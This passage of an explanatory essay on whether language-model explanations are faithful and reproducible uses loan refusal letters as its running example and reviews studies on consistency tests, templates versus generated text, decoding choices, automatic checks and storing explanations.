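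A much weaker requirement is that an explanation should support the decision. Zhao and Daumé (2025) developed a measure of this called prediction-explanation consistency. According to *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026), it uses log-odds, a way of expressing probabilities, to estimate how strongly an explanation supports one answer over another. A refusal letter that praised the applicant's finances would score badly, but one that argued convincingly that the applicant had too much debt would score well even if the decision had depended on the postcode. The measure can catch explanations that argue against the decision, but a justification the model made up afterwards could also score well.

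### Why testing one run can mislead

Tests that change the input can mislead when the model's decisions vary, because a different decision after the change may be due to chance. If the bank's language model refuses an applicant in 30% of runs, a single run without the debt would end in approval 70% of the time even if the debt had no effect.

The tester can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the model refuses another applicant 90% of the time with the debt and 60% without it. The debt matters a lot, but a single run without it would probably still end in refusal, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the letter was unfaithful. Comparing refusal rates over many runs avoids both mistakes.

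Herrewijnen and colleagues trace such problems to three assumptions behind common tests of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg had identified:

| Assumption | Why it fails for language models |
|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way | even one model can give different outputs for the same input |
| A model decides similar cases alike only if it reasons about them alike | removing a comma can change the output |
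| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | the model may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge |

The second problem affects even careful testers who use many runs. If the refusal rate changes after they delete the sentence about debt, the cause might be the missing information or the new layout of the text. They could check by making an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the punctuation, and seeing how much the rate changes. Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision, so a model that explains itself during testing may not behave like one that only decides.

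Language models sometimes still classify the sentiment of a review after testers remove every word that expresses sentiment. An explanation that cited those words would fail this test. The failure could mean that the model never relied on them, or that it used them in the original review and guessed when they were gone.

Pawar and colleagues ran each altered input three times but compared the results with a single original decision. Some of their necessity scores may therefore include ordinary variation between runs, especially in the risk task, where a change of one point counted as a different decision. Running the original input three more times would have shown how large this effect was.

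Mayne and colleagues used only one output per input in their main test, but they separately checked how much random variation could have lowered the scores. They ran two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for a hypothetical perfect observer who always predicted each model's most common answer. This observer would still be wrong whenever a model gave a less common answer, so its gain would have been 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The real explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%. By this calculation, inconsistent answers account for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's, so most of the shortfall would remain even if each model always gave the same answer to the same input.

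Their method can't judge a model's explanation that its choice was random. In one dilemma where either choice would kill five people, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked the first option "arbitrarily". Testing this would require repeating the question many times. If GPT-5.2 picked the first option every time, that reproducibility would be evidence against its explanation, because something must have favoured that option.

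### Using variation to find better explanations

If a model's explanations differ in quality, the variation allows someone to choose the better ones. Admoni and colleagues did this with two small Llama models, which answered multiple-choice questions and then explained their answers:

1. LIME or a second attribution method scored how much each word of the question had contributed to the answer.
2. The model wrote five explanations of the answer at a temperature of 0.7.
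3. The same attribution method scored how much each word of the question had contributed to each explanation.
4. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the scores for the answer and the scores for each explanation.

A high correlation means that the model used the same words for the answer and the explanation. In one example, the model answered "windy" to a question that mentioned sails. The best explanation, that wind fills the sails, had a correlation of 0.25, while the worst, which was about calm seas, had 0.08.

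For the larger model on one set of common-sense questions, the correlation measured with LIME averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations, 0.18 overall and 0.32 for the best. By this measure, it could matter a lot which explanation a user receives. But LIME's scores are partly random, which usually makes the best of five scores too high and the worst too low, so some of the gap may be noise.

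The researchers then trained the model on pairs of the best and worst explanations for each answer, so that it would learn to prefer the better one. On new questions from the same set, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21 overall and from 0.05 to 0.08 for the worst explanations. Accuracy hardly changed. Training on only the best explanations reduced the average correlation to 0.11.

Human readers would probably not have noticed the improvement. Three people rated 80 explanations for plausibility, and the average rating was almost the same for the original model (2.92 out of 3) as for the trained model (2.88).

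The choice of measure is a more serious problem. The second attribution method, Layer Integrated Gradients, tracks how the output changes as the input goes step by step from blank to the real one. For 10,880 questions, Admoni and colleagues compared how the two methods ranked the same explanations. The methods ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree equally often, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. Training with one method also mostly failed to improve scores on the other. So the training improved explanations by the researchers' chosen standard, but it is unclear whether it made them more faithful in general.

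*Self-CTRL* (2026) suggests a training goal that doesn't depend on attributions and instead scores an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict the model's sampled behaviour. By this standard, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would be a good explanation if accurate, even though the policy is poor. This standard seems better suited to the refused applicant, who also wants to know how the model will behave next time. Scoring still requires many runs, and a model could learn to give explanations that predict its behaviour in the judge's test cases but not elsewhere.

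### When agreement between runs is good evidence

How much the bank can learn from repeated letters depends on why they go wrong. Suppose there are three possible main reasons, all equally likely beforehand, and each letter names the true one 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, two letters that agree are right about 82% of the time, and three that agree are right about 93% of the time, so reproducibility would be good evidence of faithfulness.

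Now suppose that the language model always gives the cause it assumes is usual for this kind of applicant, and that this assumption is right for 60% of applicants. A thousand letters about the same applicant would all give the same cause, but the chance that it was right would still be 60%. Real models seem to make some errors of this kind, judging by the results on jailbreak attempts and the earlier credit-risk case, in which a language model ignored the scores it had received.

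Disagreement is easier to interpret. When explanations of one fixed decision conflict about its main reason, as in the ten loan letters, they can't all be right, but the conflict doesn't show which ones are wrong.

The bank would therefore learn more from letters about different applicants than from ten letters about the same one. It could rerun the classifier on altered applications to find three people whose refusals depended on income, debt and postcode respectively. A template that always named income would be wrong about two of the three. A language model whose letters varied a little might still be right about all three in most runs.

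## What does reproducibility cost in fluency and expressiveness?

A template can name factors other than income. The bank could calculate how much each factor contributed to a refusal and have a program insert the largest into a standard sentence, such as "We refused your application mainly because of your [factor]." If the calculation is deterministic, repeating the request always returns the same letter, and applicants refused for different main reasons still get different letters. But these letters tend to be stiff, and they can't cover questions the bank didn't anticipate.

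Templates are the most constrained of five designs the bank could use:

| Design | Source of the reasons | Source of the wording | What can change between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | program | program | nothing, if the calculation is deterministic |
| Fixed list of factors | language model | program | which factors appear, and their order |
| Greedy decoding | language model | language model | anything that follows a near-tie |
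| Fixed analysis, generated wording | program | language model | the wording, and any claims the model adds |
| Free generation | language model | language model | everything |

### Templates and generated text

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the loan example. The researchers took 20 excerpts from conversations in which a system had used templates to answer people's questions about a loan decision or a diabetes risk assessment. They gave an OpenAI model the same underlying explanation, the user's question and any earlier conversation, and told it to write a new answer using nothing else. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated all 20 pairs.

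| Average rating | Experts, template | Experts, generated | Lay raters, template | Lay raters, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups clearly preferred the generated answers on the first three qualities. On factual correctness, the experts preferred the templates. Feustel and colleagues report that lay raters preferred the generated answers here too, but the difference is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.42). It is safer to conclude that the lay raters didn't notice the loss of accuracy that the experts saw.

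Even the experts rarely agreed on which answers were inaccurate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.02 for the experts' ratings of factual correctness and 0.04 for the lay raters'. These figures cover only the three most consistent raters in each group. The ratings are therefore better evidence of a general difference than of errors in particular answers.

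The loss of accuracy also depended on the type of explanation the model had to put into words. When the underlying explanation was already text, the experts rated the two versions about equally, at 4.52 for the template and 4.60 for the generated answer. When it was a set of SHAP scores, they rated the generated answers at 2.35 and the templates at 4.55. The original system showed these scores as a bar chart whose direction the designers had flipped to make it easier to read. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes still read the scores in the usual direction. With that mistake, an applicant could read in a refusal letter that their high debt had counted in their favour. Lay participants still preferred the generated answers for this type of explanation.

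Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the templates were technical and less polished, so part of the gap comes from bad writing. A bank could fix that and still use templates. If its classifier uses ten factors, there are 90 ways to name the top two in order, but a program can build all 90 from ten well-written sentences. A language model could draft those sentences once, and staff could check them before the first letter goes out.

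Albert, Balfroid and colleagues (2024), in *User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations*, found a similar preference in a pilot with 25 AI researchers. Each saw three explanations of a film recommendation. The first used a template to say that the film came from the same decade as one the user had watched. For the second, a language model reworded the template, and for the third, it wrote an explanation from a graph of facts about the films. Participants liked the third best, mainly because it was more detailed and more pleasant to read. The sample was small and opinions differed widely, so this is only weak evidence.

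The language models in the pilot often added details that were not in the graph. Most seemed correct, but nobody had verified them. Albert and colleagues suggest replacing the film titles with numbers, so that the model can't draw on information about the films from its training. That would probably also remove some of the detail that participants enjoyed.

### Fixed lists of factors

When Pawar and colleagues made models choose reasons from a fixed list of names, the reasons became much more consistent. But a list can express only the factors and combinations its designers included. If it has separate entries for "income" and "debt" but none for the two together, a model can't use it to explain that the income was too low for this much debt.

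Highlighting words in the input has a similar weakness, because it identifies the evidence without explaining why it matters. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared highlighting with prose from a language model as ways to explain why a product review might be fake. Participants rated the prose higher on all six qualities measured, with the largest margins for satisfaction and understandability. But the six sets of ratings overlapped so much that participants may have been reporting one general impression.

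### Why greedy decoding can produce poor text

Greedy decoding leaves both the reasons and the wording to the language model, but always takes the most probable next word instead of drawing one at random. People don't always use the most predictable word, so the resulting text can sound flat. Greedy decoding can also get stuck repeating itself. Suppose that at the end of a sentence, the model has a 90% probability of writing the same sentence again. As long as that stays true, greedy decoding will repeat the sentence until the software cuts the text off. Sampling would stop repeating it on the tenth draw, on average.

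As Joshi and colleagues recount, Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2020 that greedy decoding often produced repetitive, degenerate text. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If the next word in the bank's letter is "income" with probability 0.5, "debt" with 0.3 and "employment" with 0.2, a threshold of 0.75 removes "employment", and the model draws from the other two. They found that text produced this way came closer to the quality and diversity of human writing. But an unlikely reason then never appears in an explanation, even if it is the true one.

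Makers of reasoning models still advise against greedy decoding. Qwen's documentation for its Qwen3 models recommends a temperature of 0.6 when the model reasons before answering, and warns in capitals against greedy decoding because it can cause "endless repetitions" and worse performance. For the newer Qwen3.6, PhilippeEiffel's *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* quotes an official recommendation of 1.0 for reasoning tasks, even with thinking mode switched off. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also strongly recommends 1.0 and warns that lower values may lead to looping. Schmalbach reported that some of the models Google has released since then ignore the temperature setting altogether.

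Greedy decoding is less likely to get stuck in a loop when writing a refusal letter of a few sentences than a reasoning trace of several thousand words. A bank could therefore let one model reason at its recommended temperature, save the conclusions, and have a second model write the letter from them with greedy decoding. The second step would usually produce the same letter from the same conclusions, but rerunning the first step could still produce different conclusions.

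Greedy decoding produces poor text because it always chooses the most likely word, but exact reproducibility doesn't require it. With a fixed seed and deterministic software, a model returns the same text every time, and that text is an ordinary sample, as fluent and varied in vocabulary as any other. The bank's system runs more slowly, but its prose is no worse.

### A fixed analysis in a language model's words

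Another approach is to fix the reasons and let only the wording vary. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) built a system with two parts. The first gives a language model SHAP scores and a few sample explanations in the user's preferred style, and has it write a short text. If a score shows that 2,090 square feet of living space added $16,382 to a predicted house price, the model might write that the space increased the price by about $16,400.

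The second part is a grader, which uses the same language model to score the text for accuracy, completeness and fluency. A word count measures conciseness. Users can set the system to reject any text whose total score is too low and show the original chart instead. But the total is a weighted combination, so a fluent text with a wrong number could pass unless accuracy has a high weight. A bank would do better to reject every letter that fails on accuracy.

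Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, used a similar design to explain predictions of whether patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital. Ordinary program code lists the main SHAP factors with their values and effects. A language model then combines this list with the patient's notes and medical reference material. The researchers generated the explanation 30 times, and a different language model scored each version from 0 to 1. It also scored a plain text version of the SHAP results:

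| Quality | SHAP text | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Almost all of the improvement is in how easy the explanation is to understand and use. The faithfulness scores are nearly equal, as one would hope if the model changed only the wording. But no doctor has rated these texts yet, and a language model acting as judge may favour prose written by language models.

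The 30 explanations mentioned essentially the same factors every time, so they scored perfectly for stability. This is not very surprising, because the researchers kept the SHAP scores and patient data fixed, and the program had already listed the factors in the prompt. The score also doesn't measure what was written about each factor. In a stricter check, an average of 72% of the required items had the right name, value and direction of effect, though that check used slightly different SHAP scores for each run and may have counted some correct statements as errors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report that the model added outside information despite explicit rules. A smaller model they tried sometimes produced false statements that patients were receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs.

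Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, added automatic checks to this kind of design. The system monitors readings such as the level in a tank. When a reading departs from normal, deterministic detectors decide whether the process really changed, the instrument failed or something corrupted the data on its way, or whether the cause remains undetermined. A language model receives the decision and the evidence and writes a short explanation for the operator. The explanation must pass six rules:

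1. It has the required format.
2. It names the cause that the detectors decided on.
3. Every number in it occurs in the evidence, allowing for rounding.
4. The check it recommends is on a list of suitable checks for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
6. It has at most 80 words.

If the text breaks any rule, the operator gets a template instead. Klymenko tested this on 260 synthetic incidents with four open models, running one of them through two software frameworks. Of the 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed, and the other four failed only because they lacked a closing bracket.

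The same models were much worse at deciding. When Klymenko gave them the detectors' evidence and asked them to name the cause, they were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. With only the raw readings, they were right in 5% to 41%. One model blamed the instrument for 259 of the 260 incidents, and 38% of its answers were correct. The largest of the four models had 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well today's strongest models would do. But they support leaving a decision to a specialised program if the bank already has a good one.

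The rules can't correct a wrong decision. The detectors were wrong in 26 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the error. These explanations accurately described what the detectors decided but gave the operator false information about the tank.

A model can also pass all six rules by writing very little. The smallest model often just restated what the cause meant, as in "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process", which gives an operator little more than a template would. It quoted a measurement from the evidence in only 14% of its explanations. The largest model did so in 65%, but took about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with a quarter of a second for the smallest.

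The rules missed other errors because they check only whether a number occurs in the evidence, not whether the text uses it correctly. Two explanations gave the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the decision as the duration of a fault. Klymenko, who built the system, judged 46 of 50 accepted explanations faithful, but an independent rater might have been stricter.

Exact wording can matter little in a design like this. In the test with two frameworks, Klymenko used greedy decoding, yet the same model gave identical text through both for only 206 of the 260 incidents. All the explanations still passed the rules, so they always named the same cause. A bank that generated its letters this way would fail a test of exact reproducibility about a fifth of the time, but no applicant would receive a different main reason on a second request.

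### What free generation adds

A model that generates text freely can adapt an explanation to the reader. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) reports a study in which 759 people read either generic or personalised explanations of film recommendations, all written by language models. The personalised explanations met readers' needs better and made them more interested in watching the films, although some people interviewed afterwards found very detailed ones redundant. Film recommendations are meant to make people want to watch the film, but a refusal letter that persuades an applicant to accept the refusal may not be a good explanation, because the applicant might have good grounds to challenge it.

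The same freedom lets the model fill gaps with invented details. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), both a larger and a smaller language model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre when they had to explain recommendations without any information about the user's preferences. A language model that knows only that the bank refused a loan might similarly invent a missed payment.

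Fluent explanations can also make readers more confident without teaching them much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. By the formula Mayne and colleagues used, the explanations removed about 5% of the errors, far less than the 11% to 37% they found when other language models made the predictions. The tasks differed, but people may learn less from such explanations than language models do.

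### Arguments for keeping the variation

Joshi and colleagues, who oppose making language models deterministic, found in experiments that tests with a single greedy answer missed both abilities and faults. A model could look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt but fail when they reworded it, and rare dangerous answers appeared only after many samples. They also point to self-consistency, a method that has a model solve a problem several times and uses the most common answer. This makes models considerably more accurate on school mathematics problems, but it can't work if every attempt is the same.

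These are good reasons for the bank to sample many letters while it tests the system, but they don't show that an applicant should receive a different letter on each request. The bank can study the range of letters privately and still send only one.

Someone who hasn't decided yet can benefit more directly from differing explanations, as Herrewijnen and colleagues argue, but the differences don't have to come from chance. The bank could ask one model for the best case for a loan and another for the best case against it, and both answers could be fully reproducible.

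Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, compared planned variety with the accidental kind. They gave 971 first-year students three explanations of a piece of code. Some students got the results of sending the same prompt three times. Others got one explanation of what the code does, one of the concept behind it and one of its goal. On open questions, the students with planned variety gave about eight percentage points more correct answers for each of the three programs:

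| Program | Same prompt three times | Three different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a list of numbers | 40.2% | 47.9% |
| Randomising a text | 57.7% | 65.8% |
| Counting a character | 62.4% | 70.1% |

The effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.095), and there was no significant difference on multiple-choice questions or in how helpful students found the explanations. The evidence for planned variety is therefore weak, but the experiment gives no reason to think that random variation from a single prompt would serve readers better.

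How much a model's answers vary between runs can also indicate how far to trust them. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) asked four models 130 questions, five times each at a temperature of 0.7, and calculated the entropy of the answers. They used the AUC to test how well entropy flags errors. Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the four models scored between 0.64 and 0.80. The signal was much stronger for tasks such as following a format (0.96) than for multiple-choice questions (0.66). Picking the main reason for a refusal from a handful of candidates seems closer to multiple choice.

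Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, used the explanations themselves. Their method estimates how confident a model should be in an answer a to a question q:

p(a | q) = Σ wₙ p(a | q, eₙ)

The model generates several explanations e₁, e₂ and so on, and estimates the probability that each one follows logically from the question. These estimates are scaled to add up to 1 and used as the weights wₙ. The model then computes the probability of the answer given the question and each explanation. Suppose three explanations of a loan case have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and lead the model to recommend refusal with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The overall confidence in refusal is the weighted average, 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.02, or 0.70. An unweighted average would be 0.60, because the explanation judged least logical would count as much as the others.

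Becker and Soatto's method separated right answers from wrong ones better than earlier methods did, on average across five sets of questions. They tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it requires probabilities that companies no longer provide for many of their models. It also measures confidence in an answer, not whether any one explanation is faithful.

A bank could borrow the basic idea by generating five drafts of each letter and passing the case to an employee if the drafts give different main reasons. The applicant would still receive only one letter, but the process would take five times as much computation and would miss errors that all five drafts share.

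### Storing the first explanation

The simplest way to return the same text twice is to save it. The bank generates a letter once, stores it with the decision, and sends the stored copy whenever anyone asks again. This works with any language model at any temperature, takes a few kilobytes of storage, and keeps working after the vendor retires the model.

Storing each explanation gives the bank a fixed record of what it told the applicant. If the system looks up explanations by decision rather than by prompt, two employees can't give the same person conflicting reasons, even if they word their questions differently. The bank can also meet the record-keeping rule in Regulation B, and a court can examine the exact text that the applicant relied on.

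Storing a letter doesn't make it more likely to be true. Suppose the bank refused 1,000 people with identical applications and stored a separate letter for each. If the main reasons split as in the original ten letters, about 500 letters would cite income, 300 debt and 200 employment. Each applicant would get a consistent answer, but applicants who compared letters would find different reasons for identical cases. Storing one letter per set of application data would remove the inconsistency, though all 1,000 applicants might then receive the same wrong reason.

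An auditor also learns less from a stored letter than from one the bank can derive again, because the stored copy proves what the bank wrote but not how it arrived at the reasons. To show how it did, the bank would also need to save the application, the version of the classifier and the results of any calculations. If someone later finds an error, the bank should issue a correction and keep both versions, since overwriting the first would destroy the record of what it told the applicant.

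### How much of the trade-off is unavoidable?

The cost depends on what the bank has to reproduce:

| What the bank needs | How it can get it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| the letter it already sent | storage | almost nothing |
| the same reasons in a newly written letter | a fixed analysis, generated wording and checks | claims that it can't check |
| the same letter, generated again from the start | a template | answers to unplanned questions |
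| the same letter, generated again from the start | a language model with a fixed seed and deterministic software | speed, and the use of most commercial models |

None of these rows requires dull prose. Good writers can improve templates, and fixing the seed doesn't change the quality of generated text. Expressiveness is harder to reconcile with checking. In the film studies, the details that made generated explanations more engaging were often unverified, and a model can repeat an invented detail word for word in every run.

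Follow-up questions make this conflict hard to avoid. Suppose the applicant asks whether having her sister guarantee the loan would help. A template can answer only if someone wrote the answer in advance, while a language model will produce a fluent answer whether or not it has evidence. If the classifier uses guarantor details, the bank can rerun it with the sister's details and have the model report the result. If it doesn't, the model's answer should be that a guarantor wouldn't change the classifier's decision, with a referral to an employee.
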